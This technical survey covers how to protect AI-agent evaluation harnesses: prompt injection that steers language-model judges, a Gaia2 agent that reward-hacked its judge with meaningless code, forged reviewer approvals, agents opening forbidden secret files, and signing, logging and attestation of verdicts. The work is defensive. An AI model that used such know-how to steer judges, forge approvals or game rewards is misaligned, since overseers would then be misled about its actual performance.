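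Continuing an interrupted run is better than replacing it. In the 25-game study, a supervisor program restarts the agent's software up to ten times per game, keeping its files and the state of the game. If the harness can't continue a run, it can at least report how many runs are missing. *From Evidence to Action* reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs. In the outage example, coverage without reruns is 86%, so the true success rate must lie between 0.38, if every missing run would have failed, and 0.52, if every one would have succeeded.

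### Text that steers a judge

A language-model judge bases its score on a single input that combines its instructions with the submitted work (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026), so text in the work can steer the score. A steered verdict still passes authentication because it did come from the judge, so developers have to protect the judge's input separately.

One defence is to mark the submitted work as data. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version called spotlighting, in which the harness puts special symbols around untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) instead presents the work as the result of a pretend tool call, since developers already train models to treat tool results as less authoritative than a user's request.

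Such marks don't force the model to treat the text as data. *PARSE* (2026) describes spotlighting as effective against obvious injected instructions but not against ones that resemble the document's normal content. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from a text's style more than from its role tag. A mark is therefore weakest when the submission sounds like a grader's instructions, as a code review or test report might for innocent reasons.

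A stronger mark can still fail when the judge has to use the work as instructions. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which marks data without adding symbols to the text, reports that all the successful attacks involved a developer explicitly asking the model to use the marked data as instructions. Some evaluations require this. If the rubric for task 17 includes whether the agent's installation guide works, the judge has to follow the guide. It should do so in a sandbox that contains neither the rubric nor the score.

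Developers can also train models to respect the difference in authority. *IH-Challenge* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to follow higher-priority instructions when lower-priority text conflicts with them. The method relies heavily on the model generalising to situations unlike its training tasks. This is a particular concern for a judge in a training loop, because the agent may produce thousands of submissions and is rewarded whenever the judge mishandles an unfamiliar one.

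Another defence is to convert documents to a standard form before the judge reads them. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a process that removes invisible text and metadata from a manuscript and produces a plain-text version. The process logs what it removes, and reviewers never see the log. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a large review pilot for the AAAI conference that also converted papers to text, but did so because the model misread equations and tables.

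Conversion leaves visible text in place. A harness could go further and have another model paraphrase the work, but *PARSE* notes that paraphrasing also rewrites legitimate authoritative language. Paraphrasing is unsuitable for task 17 because it would produce a different patch.

A constrained format limits what the judge can return. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, the judge passes or fails each item on a list of specific outcomes, and the submission passes only if every item does. A steered judge can still write "pass", but the developer can see which item it got wrong and what evidence it relied on. The harness also needs a rule for replies that don't fit the format. According to Masters and colleagues, OpenAI's Evals library gives such replies the lowest available score. This keeps a malformed reply from counting as a pass, but it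 hides how often the judge gave one.

A judge's agreement with people is weak evidence that it can resist steering. On five tasks from the *sudo L7* project, three candidate judges agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did. That is a good result for ordinary submissions, though both engineers had seen the judges' verdict wherever all three agreed. It doesn't show how the judges would perform on submissions from an agent trained against them.

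### Checking effects instead of reports

The judge has less to misread if the harness checks the agent's work rather than the agent's description of it. In *Multi-step SWE*, when agents reported that a step was complete and named no shortcomings, the step still failed 57% of the time. The failure rate for all steps was 65%, so these confident reports were only slightly informative. Claude Opus 5.5's confident reports were wrong 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7.

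*Claw-Eval* (2026) draws its evidence from a record of the agent's actions, logs from the services that received the agent's requests, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. If an agent falsely claims to have sent an email, the mail service's log will contain no such request. *Multi-step SWE* applies the same idea to software upgrades by querying the running application for its version instead of reading it from a settings file, which an agent can edit without upgrading anything.

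### How an agent fooled Gaia2's judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combined checks on effects with a language-model judge, and training exposed a weakness in the judge. The benchmark gives agents a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, calendars and other everyday tasks. Its evaluator ignores how an agent looks for information and checks only write actions, which change something, such as sending a message or deleting an event.

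The evaluator compares these actions with a list of correct ones that human annotators prepared. The process has four parts:

1. It checks that the agent used each type of write action the correct number of times.
2. It matches each correct action to one of the agent's actions. Details such as the identifier of an email must be identical, while a language-model judge decides whether flexible text, such as the body of the email, is equivalent.
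3. It checks that the agent respected dependencies between actions and, where relevant, acted at the right time.
4. It reports success only if it can match every correct action.

Froger and colleagues compared this evaluator with a language model that received all the actions and criteria at once, using 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures.

| Evaluator | Agreement with the labels | Precision | Recall |
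|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Exact checks, with a judge only for flexible text | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded. When the judge was used alone, almost half of the runs it accepted were failures, compared with about 1% of those the combined evaluator accepted.

The researchers also used the combined evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent exploited an early version of it. This happened in search tasks, where the only write action is the agent's answer to the user. The exact checks therefore had little to verify, and the reward depended almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept the answers as correct.

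The fix was an additional, task-independent judge check on the style of the message. In later experiments, it stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. But the check is still a language model reading text that the agent wrote, so an agent that is more capable or trained for longer might find a weakness in it too. For search tasks with a short answer, such as the name of a city, it would be more robust to require the answer in a separate field and compare it exactly with the correct answer.

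Even a precision of 0.99 on labelled runs doesn't rule out exploits of this kind. The labelled runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, but the agent in training was rewarded for anything the evaluator accepted. Exact checks can also be too strict, because the evaluator rejects a message sent through a different app from the one in the annotators' solution, even if the message reaches the right person.

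### Who sent a message

In many systems, several agents share one conversation. An author might write a patch, a reviewer might comment on it and a judge might score it. If the harness stores their messages as one text, with a label such as "Reviewer" before each message, any agent that can write to the conversation can also write the label. If the harness then keeps any patch with an approval under the reviewer's label, the author can approve its own patch by writing that label and an approval.

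The harness has to identify the sender of each message itself. It can give each agent a separate connection, note which connection a message came through, and store the sender in a field that no agent can edit. It should accept an approval or score only if that field names the agent assigned to give it, whatever the message says. *Continual Learning Exam* tells runs apart in a similar way, giving each run its own credential for requests. Agents must not be able to read one another's credentials, or the agent that produced the work could connect as its reviewer.

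Records can attribute an output to the wrong sender without any forgery. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* explains that evaluators often replay the correct actions in the same environment the agent used. In 68% of 2,334 records of airline customer-service tasks, the harness had added the evaluator's replay to the agent's list of actions. A researcher reading those records would credit the agent with steps it never took. In the robot project, after a connection dropped, requests meant for a model went to an unrelated program, which replied with an authorisation error. A harness that didn't check where the reply came from could have recorded it as the model's answer.

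A reliable sender field protects the harness's decisions, but the agents still read one another's messages as text. Ye and colleagues found that a model may respond to how a message sounds even when its sender is correctly labeled. Important actions should therefore depend on the harness's record, not on an agent's belief that someone approved them. In one part of Gaia2, for example, the main agent must work through other agents that control the apps and report back to it. The evaluator checks the resulting changes in the apps, so a false report of success doesn't raise the score.

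Even a genuine message from the evaluator can mislead a reviewer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes experiments in which separate reviewing agents blocked most of the hacks that coding agents submitted. But most of the reviewers let more hacks through when they saw that the default evaluator had passed the work. If the review is meant to be independent, the harness should withhold the evaluator's verdict until the reviewer has given its own.

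These arrangements assume that the harness controls every connection. When messages pass through machines it doesn't control, each sender also has to sign them.

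## Signing verdicts and the evidence behind them

Suppose the evaluator for task 17 runs on one machine and the harness on another, and the verdict of 0.4 waits in a shared queue until the harness collects it. Any program that can write to the queue can change the number or put an old verdict in its place. The harness can detect this with the help of four cryptographic tools:

- A hash function turns any file into a short string. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If the verdict contains the hash of the patch, the harness can confirm that the verdict is about this patch. A hash alone doesn't stop forgery, because anyone who changes the verdict can also compute its new hash.
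- A message authentication code (MAC) is a short code that depends on both a message and a secret key. The evaluator and the harness share the key. The evaluator sends the code along with the 0.4, and the harness recomputes it. A forger without the key can't produce the right code for 0.9.
- A digital signature uses two keys. The evaluator signs the verdict with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one.
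- A nonce is a random number for a single use. The harness sends a new one with each patch, and the evaluator includes it in the verdict. Last week's verdict contains the wrong nonce, so it can't pass as today's.

### The fields of a signed verdict

A signature on the bare number 0.4 would be equally valid for any patch on any task. The evaluator therefore has to sign a message that identifies what the score belongs to. Each field prevents a different substitution:

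| Field | On task 17 | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run 52, attempt 3 | The agent submits the same patch as last week and receives last week's verdict, from before the developer added harder tests |
| Task | Task 17 | An empty patch passes task 18, whose tests are broken, and the verdict counts for an empty patch on task 17 |
| Hash of the submitted work | The patch's hash | One patch earns 0.9 and a different patch gets the credit |
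| Evaluator version | Version 2.1 | The verdict comes from version 2.0, which counted timeouts as passes |
| Rubric hash | The hash of the ten hidden tests | The right program runs with tests that accept anything |
| Score | 0.4 | Someone attaches 0.9 to a genuine signature |
| Nonce | A new random number | The queue delivers one verdict twice and both copies count, or an earlier verdict answers a request to score the patch again |
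| Time | When the evaluator finished | A program holds a verdict back for days, and the harness can't tell that it is old |

Some of these protections overlap, since a harness that stores each request beside its nonce could look up the run and the task there. It is still better to include both in the signed verdict, for auditors who have only that.

The fields also have to identify content, not just labels. *Request-Response Binding Issues in httpbis-message-signatures-15*, a mailing-list post about a draft standard for signing web messages, describes how a party in some applications might be able to change a vote or a timestamp afterwards if the signed response refers only to the signature on the request. The verdict on task 17 should therefore contain the hash of the patch itself, even if the harness also signed the request that delivered it.

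A rubric often consists of several files, and the hash has to cover all of them. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) gives a method for a similar problem, recording which policy allowed or denied an AI agent's use of a tool. The method hashes each file separately, lists the hashes with the file names in sorted order, and hashes the list, so renaming or replacing any file changes the result. The proposal is an individual draft from a company that makes software for such receipts, not an internet standard, but much of its security advice also applies to verdicts. For example, Farley warns that a policy hash is only a label unless others can recompute it from the files. A developer who needs to keep a rubric secret during training can still give it to an auditor later, who can then recompute the hash.

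Farley's receipts contain a timestamp but no nonce by default. The draft recommends rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when someone presents them as current, so a receipt can still be replayed for up to a day. That is too long for an evaluator that scores thousands of patches an hour, so signed verdicts also need a nonce. An auditor of old verdicts shouldn't apply the age limit, because every verdict more than 24 hours old would fail.

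When a verdict arrives, the harness should:

1. Check the signature with a public key it already holds.
2. Compare the run, task, patch hash, evaluator version and rubric hash with its own records.
3. Confirm that the nonce belongs to this request and hasn't come back before.
4. Check that the verdict isn't too old.
5. Use the score.

*RFC 9421*, a specification for signing web messages from the internet standards body IETF, warns that its signing tools aren't enough to secure an application. Its security considerations include skipped signature checks, signatures that cover too little of the message, and replay.

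If a check fails, the harness should fail closed, though it can first ask the evaluator to resend the same signed verdict. Unlike a rerun, this doesn't give the agent another chance to succeed.

### One fixed form before signing

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same verdict in different ways. One might write the score as 0.4 and the other as 0.40, or they might order the fields differently. If the harness rewrites the verdict before checking it, a genuine signature will fail.

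Bytes that can have two meanings are more dangerous. If the evaluator joins the run number and the task number without a separator, run 1 of task 17 and run 11 of task 7 both become "117", so a signature on one is also valid for the other. A message with two score fields creates a similar problem if the checking program reads the first and the training program reads the second.

Farley's draft addresses this by using a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data, with sorted fields and no optional spaces. The details are still easy to get wrong. The draft allows two layouts for a receipt, each with its own rule about which bytes to sign, and a program that applies the wrong rule will reject genuine receipts. An early version also contradicted itself about whether to sign the data or a hash of it.

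A reply on another mailing list, *Re: Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS*, warns that signing an abstract message leaves much more room for exploitable mistakes, and cites numerous vulnerabilities in XML signature software. Verdicts can usually use a simpler design, in which the evaluator signs the exact bytes it sends, and the harness checks the signature on those bytes before interpreting them and stores them unchanged. The harness should still reject duplicate fields, since the evaluator could produce them by mistake.

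### Who can use the key

A valid signature shows only that someone used the private key. If the key is in a file that the agent's user account can read, the agent can sign a score of 0.9 itself, so the signature doesn't prove that the score came from the evaluator. On task 17, the patch also runs during scoring, so the process that runs it must not have access to the key either.

Software companies face the same problem when a build service runs customers' code and then signs a statement about what it built. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, recommends signing with a private key that only the component producing the statement can use. The security company Legit Security quotes stricter SLSA requirements for resisting forgery by customers. The environment that runs a customer's build steps must not have access to the key, and the build service must generate or verify every field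 in the statement.

A forger may not need a copy of the signing key. Even if a developer keeps the key in hardware that never releases it, an agent can get a valid signature on a made-up score of 0.9 if the signing service signs whatever it receives. A signature from such a service doesn't show that the score came from the evaluator. The service should accept scores only from the evaluator's own process, compute the patch hash itself, and take the run identifier and nonce from the harness's request.

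The harness also needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. If it accepts a key enclosed in the message, a forger can create a new key pair, sign the 0.9 with the private key and enclose the public key, and the signature will match. Farley calls accepting an enclosed key worse than having no signature, because it gives false assurance. For task 17, the developer can store the evaluator's public key in the harness's settings, where the agent can't change it.

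If someone steals the private key, every verdict signed with it becomes suspect, even those dated before the theft, because the thief can write any date. Changing keys regularly limits how many verdicts one theft affects.

### When a shared key is enough

A MAC is enough if the evaluator and the harness belong to the same developer and nobody else has to check the verdicts. But anyone who can check a verdict can also forge one. If ten training machines hold the shared key, an agent that breaks into any of them can forge verdicts for all ten. With signatures, those machines need only the public key, which can't be used to forge verdicts.

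Outside auditors need signatures because a MAC can't show them that the evaluator gave a particular score. The developer holds the MAC key and could have computed a valid code for any score at any time. An auditor who received the key could forge verdicts too.

A signature doesn't protect the auditor from a dishonest developer who controls the private key. Farley's draft treats a signed piece of evidence as independent support only if someone other than the receipt's issuer controls the key. An auditor who doubts the developer therefore needs another organisation to run the evaluator and sign its verdicts with a key the developer can't use.

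In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the US post-quantum standards. A new signing system should therefore use one of those standards and make the algorithm easy to replace. Farley's draft already recommends one of them, ML-DSA-65, for new systems. The label "post-quantum" isn't enough reason to trust a scheme, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers.

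### Logs that reveal later changes

Signatures on individual verdicts don't show whether any verdicts are missing. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so deleting or reordering entries in the middle leaves hashes that don't match. If someone changes entry 5 from 0.4 to 0.9, its hash also stops matching the one in entry 6. Updating the hash in entry 6 changes entry 6's own hash, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

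If the entries are unsigned, anyone who can write to the log can rewrite the rest of the chain in moments. Signing them limits this to people who can use the key. But anyone who can delete entries can still remove the latest ones without breaking the chain, because no later entry contains their hashes. If a log has four passes and six failures, and the last two entries are failures, deleting those two raises the success rate from 40% to 50% and leaves every remaining hash and signature valid. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, since the entry an operator would like to hide is usually a recent one.

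Someone outside the operator's control must hold a copy of the number of entries and the latest hash to detect such deletions, because whoever deletes entries could also delete a copy kept beside the log. If the developer sends this copy to an auditor every hour, only verdicts from the past hour can disappear unnoticed. A developer could also keep two internally consistent logs and show them to different auditors, who can discover this only by comparing what they received.

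A public log can serve as the outside copy. Farley describes submitting receipts to one such log, Rekor, which provides independent evidence of when each receipt existed. If a key is later stolen, the log also shows which receipts predate the theft and so can't be the thief's work.

A chain also preserves any falsehood in the original entries. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a chained log of reinforcement learning that records every environment step and model update. A checking program repeats each recorded step from the same random seed and compares the resulting state and reward with the log. This shows that nobody edited the log later and that the steps are reproducible, but not that the claimed training procedure produced them.

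### Signing the evidence behind a reward

A signed score doesn't tell an auditor why the evaluator gave it. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh signs a record of the agent's actions and then computes the reward from that record. The agent can run commands, write files and declare that it has finished. Everything it can affect lies behind a recorded path:

- Commands: The signer records each command before it runs. Afterwards, the harness adds the output, the exit code and the hash of every file in the workspace.
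- Network requests: A proxy receives all requests and forwards none of them. It gets each request signed before it answers, and refuses the request if it can't.
- Forbidden files: The operating system reports whenever a program opens one of the watched files, and the signer records the event.
- Services: Each service that the agent uses, such as a simulated cloud, runs in its own container and keeps its own log. The harness adds the service's final state and log to the record at the end.

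The signer and its key are on a network that the agent can't reach. After the run, an evaluator without network access checks the record's signatures. The reward is 0 if the record is missing, has a gap, or contains an invalid signature. Otherwise, the evaluator scores each task requirement 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if every requirement scores 1. The same record always gives the same reward, so anyone with the record can recompute the reward offline.

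The operating system reports when an agent opens a forbidden file, even if the agent does so without naming it, for example by searching a whole folder. The evaluator therefore doesn't use the agent's transcript or search the commands for forbidden words.

Ghosh released three tasks. In one, the agent writes a small software library and reports whether its tests passed. A correct library passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the last, whose data contradicts the documentation, so the honest report is that the tests failed. The evaluator runs the tests' checks itself and compares the agent's report with those results and with the recorded test run.

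In another task, the agent must replace a leaked access key everywhere it is in use, without opening two locations that hold other services' secrets. The third task is the same except for one extra paragraph in the instructions.

### The release gate

A signed record can still lead to a wrong reward if the evaluator applies a faulty rule. Ghosh therefore tests each evaluator before releasing a task. In this release gate, scripts replace the agent in the same harness, and the evaluator must score honest solutions 1 and scripted cheats 0.

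The library task has two honest solutions and 22 cheats, and the key-replacement tasks share two honest solutions and 18 cheats. The honest solutions use different methods so that the evaluator doesn't reward only one way of working. Most of the cheats do the whole job honestly and then add one violation, which shows that the violation itself causes the score of zero. For example, one cheat sends the new secret to a chat channel in encoded form, and another reports that the tests both passed and failed.

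Trial runs and deliberate attacks uncovered faults that the first set of scripted cheats had missed. A script that stored the new secret backwards earned full marks until Ghosh extended the search for copied secrets. Some honest work had also scored 0. For every new hole discovered, a new version of the task adds a scripted cheat that exploits it.

The same method would work for task 17 without signatures. The developer could test the evaluator with two correct repairs written differently, an empty patch, one that hard-codes the expected answers and one that prints a false test result. This method can only show that the evaluator resists the cheats someone has thought of. Ghosh acknowledges that one cheat still works in the library task. A correct library that treats the contradictory case specially can pass all 17 visible tests, truthfully report this and score 1.

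### What happened when models attempted the tasks

Ghosh ran three Claude 5.5 models on the two key-replacement tasks and counted the runs in which they opened the forbidden secrets file:

| Model | Original instructions | With the added paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All three | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

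The agents typically opened the file while searching the whole repository for the leaked key, often in a final check that no copies remained. Some filtered the file out of the search results, but the search had already opened it. An evaluator that examined only the final state would have missed that access. The added paragraph repeated the restriction at that point in the instructions and explained that filtering the results didn't make the search acceptable. The number of runs that met every requirement rose from 11 to 23 out of 24.

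These results compare two sets of instructions. Ghosh signed the records in both cases, so the fall from 11 to 0 isn't evidence that signing prevents misconduct. The samples are also small. The difference is statistically significant overall and for Haiku, but not for Sonnet or Opus. Haiku's 7 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate from 53% to 98%. The experiment used only one task. The paragraph changed both the position and the wording of the restriction, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

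Opus met every requirement in all 16 of its runs on the library task. Across 127 runs on eight tasks, it never took a shortcut that the evaluator would have rewarded. But only one of the eight tasks is public, and Ghosh notes that an agent trained against these evaluators might find loopholes that ordinary runs don't reveal.

The records have known gaps. The file monitor watches only named files, so it would miss a copy made before the run. The search for leaked secrets can find them in several common encodings but not when encrypted, and covers only the workspace, not temporary files elsewhere. The system doesn't record attempts to look up internet addresses, although outside names don't resolve. The evaluator checks only certain lines of the agent's report and ignores the rest.

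Ghosh also has a commercial interest in the method. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, makes the signer and offers 18 unreleased tasks to other companies under a commercial licence. Outsiders can test the public code and tasks, but they can check the results on the unreleased tasks only if the company gives them access.

### When signing adds nothing

If one trusted process runs the evaluator, collects the score and passes it directly to training, signing the score adds no protection in transit. An attacker who can change a score of 0.4 to 0.9 inside that process can also make the process sign the 0.9. The developer's first priority should be to keep the agent's code out of that process.

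*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. One environment runs the agent's code and returns its outputs. A trusted process elsewhere holds the expected answers and decides the score. Even if the agent's code takes over the test environment, it can't declare a pass or read the answers there.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to SplitBench and tested the conversions with 429 attacks. The original evaluators accepted 230 of these attacks, while SplitBench accepted none. Signing the original evaluators' verdicts would have produced 230 valid signatures on false passes. When agents could read the grading code, 25% of their new attacks on SplitBench succeeded, mostly by exploiting weak tests in the original tasks.

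*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, compares signed and unsigned records. One scripted agent sent out a secret and then removed the evidence from a transcript in its own workspace. A keyword-based judge missed the theft when it read this transcript, but caught it when it read an unsigned copy that the harness had kept out of the agent's reach. Across all eight scripted agents, unsigned copies kept this way were as good for detection as signed records.

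The signatures helped only to detect later changes. Ghosh deleted four entries from the signed record and updated the hashes in its list of files, after which the record failed its signature check. The unsigned copy had no such protection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity to alter its transcript in 40 runs and never did, so the demonstration doesn't show how often real agents would try.

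Preserved evidence is also useful when the evaluator turns out to be wrong. After those 40 runs, Ghosh found two faults in the scoring program, corrected them, and rescored the same signed records without running the agent again. In an earlier part of the study, all 1,275 signed verdicts came out the same when recomputed. A reader still has to trust Ghosh's account of who could use the key, because the records don't prove it.

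Signatures become more useful once a verdict leaves the process that produced it:

| Where the verdict goes | What can go wrong | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stays inside one trusted process | Nothing that a signature would reveal | Isolation from the agent |
| Directly to another of the developer's machines | Another program poses as the evaluator | An authenticated connection or a MAC |
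| Through a shared queue | Other programs add, change or repeat verdicts | A MAC or a signature, with a nonce |
| Into long-term storage | Someone edits or deletes verdicts later | Signatures and an outside copy of the latest hash and count |
| To another organisation | The two sides disagree about what the evaluator reported | A signature with a key that only the evaluator's organisation controls |

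An authenticated connection protects a verdict only while it travels between two machines. A signature stays with the verdict and protects it wherever it goes, including in a queue or a storage folder.

Repeating the evaluation can sometimes replace a signature. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes running a task's own grader again on the saved output and comparing the result with the recorded score. This can reveal an altered score without keys if the saved output is intact and the grader always gives the same result for the same output. A language-model judge may score the same output differently the second time, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether someone had changed the original score.

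## Proving which model and rubric produced the verdict

A signature on a verdict identifies who held the key, but it can't show which model or rubric that party used. Suppose the developer of task 17 also wants to know whether the patch is readable, and pays an outside company to run a language-model judge. The company signs every verdict, including the fields for the evaluator version and the rubric hash, but it fills in those fields itself. It could score the patch with a smaller model and a different rubric, enter the agreed version and hash, and still produce a valid signature.

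The developer needs evidence that particular weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, ran with the agreed prompt, rubric and sampling settings (controls on how randomly the model chooses words). Any of these can change without notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) explains that a provider might save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely. It might also send requests to another version when the usual one is busy. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. Faults can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept the model from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks.

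If the judge in a self-improvement loop becomes more lenient halfway through a run, every later score rises, and the loop may keep changes that did not improve the agent.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is an isolated, encrypted area of a machine that even the machine's owner and operating system can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement of what it loaded there. If the judge runs in such an environment, the developer can check it in four steps:

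1. Measurement: As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the program. The hash can also cover the model's weights, the prompt, the rubric and the sampling settings, and a change to any of them gives a different result.
2. Nonce: The developer sends a new nonce with its request.
3. Hardware signature: The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that nobody can extract. The manufacturer's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine device.
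4. Comparison: The developer compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.

These steps show what started but don't connect it to a score. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) makes that connection by having the measured program hash its input and output and include the hash in the signed statement. Anyone can read the program's code to confirm that it hashes the real input and output, and the measurement shows that this code ran. The check caught all 210 simulated attacks, which edited the program, the statement or the output.

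The argument depends on the developer being able to read the program's code. Otherwise, a match with the approved list shows only that the same unknown program ran again. The measurement also describes the program only at startup. In the robot task that Zheng and colleagues describe, the submission changed the evaluator's data during scoring, so an attestation from startup would still have matched the approved list.

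### An attested bundle for grant reviews

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the rubric it declared. In Bicakci's design, each proposal therefore gets a signed bundle containing:

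- a hash of the file the applicant submitted
- a hash of the text after normalisation
- a hash of the model's full input, which consists of the system prompt, the rubric and that text
- the model's output and its hash
- the measurement and the hardware's attestation report
- a timestamp from a trusted authority

The protected environment creates a new signing key for each session, and the attestation report certifies that key. A signature made with the key therefore links the review to the measured model and rubric. The agency records the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software in a public log when it adopts them. An auditor can then check a bundle against the log without seeing the rubric.

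Bicakci says the bundle can show only that the approved model and rubric processed the submitted proposal and that nobody altered the output afterwards. A biased rubric would produce equally valid bundles, so the bundle can't show that the review was fair or scientifically sound. The bundle is only a proposed design, and Bicakci reports no prototype or measurements of speed or cost.

A training loop would need a few additions. The agency normalises proposals outside the protected environment, so an auditor has to repeat that step to confirm the model received the whole text. The input hash doesn't cover the sampling settings, so these must be part of the measured configuration. A loop that scores the same patch twice would also need a separate nonce for each submission, which the bundle lacks. Whoever keeps the approved list also has to be trustworthy, and Bicakci would prefer an independent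 body to the agency.

### What attestation costs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, did build a prototype, for safety tests in which the auditor and the model's owner don't trust each other. Each encrypts its material so that only the protected environment can read it. The environment runs the test and publishes the result with hashes of the model, the test code and the data. The prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor (GPU). Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

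| Set-up | Price | Tokens per second | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Their prices imply about 48 times. At 1.84 tokens a second, a judge would take about four and a half minutes to write a 500-token critique, far too slow for most training runs.

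Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Cai and colleagues tested a similar model on an Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports attestation. Protection reduced its throughput by 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. A judge model that handles many requests at once could therefore use attestation with little loss of throughput if its provider has this hardware.

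The prototype also had a lower test score than the GPU version. It used a 4-bit copy of the model to fit into the protected environment, while the GPU ran a 16-bit version with a different context size. Attestation can prove that the 4-bit copy came from the full model, but a score for one may not apply to the other.

Attestation also requires trust in the hardware manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues list several known kinds of attack on such hardware. Nvidia does not claim to protect the H100 against sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the field. A developer can run the same evaluation on hardware from several manufacturers and let each reader decide which one to trust. However, an attacker who breaks any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose a secret model or rubric.

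### Why an attested verdict can still be wrong

Jin and colleagues attested guardrails, which are programs that check an AI agent's actions or answers for safety. Their system added about 34% to response times and raised the hourly price of the machine from about $0.01 to $0.19, mainly because the whole guardrail program had to fit in memory. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. One guardrail they used caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their test, so an unsafe answer could easily have come with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also search for answers that fool it. An attested judge has the same weakness if an agent learns to steer its verdicts.

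The experiments also show how an attestation can fail to cover the model. The measured program sent its requests to language models on outside services, including the model behind the safety guardrail. The attestation proved which program sent each request and what the request contained, but not which weights produced the answer. Proving which model judged a patch requires running that model in an attested environment too.

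### Testing a provider from outside

A developer whose provider doesn't offer attestation can look in the judge's outputs for evidence of which model produced them, but simple tests often fail. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name fails if the provider instructs it to give a different one. Benchmark scores barely differed between several original models and their quantised copies, and a provider that recognises a benchmark can send those questions to the right model. A statistical comparison of many outputs worked better on a larger model, but it no longer detected the quantised copy when the provider used that copy for only 20% of requests.

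Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this kind of partial substitution. It needs the claimed model's weights but receives only text from the provider. For each response, it calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising the claimed model finds token $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprise it would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A high $z$ means the response contains words that the claimed model would rarely choose.

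An honest provider's sampling settings tend to shift all responses together, whereas partial substitution makes only some of them unusual. The test therefore adjusts the temperature until the scores average about zero, then counts the responses with $z$ above 3. It raises an alarm if that count exceeds a threshold of 5 to 8 out of 200 responses, depending on the model and the type of request.

A 200-request audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The false alarm rate was at or below 6.9% for all 26 ordinary honest services. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of responses, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, the substitute was an older release of the same model, and the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the provider replaced a quarter of the responses.

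Some providers also return the probability the model gave each token. Comparing these probabilities with those from the developer's own copy of the model is more sensitive than comparing text, and Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software check they tested. But the probabilities vary somewhat with hardware and software, and many providers don't return them. A check that compares only their average is also easy to defeat. Its performance fell to near chance when Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantised model's temperature so that its average matched the original's.

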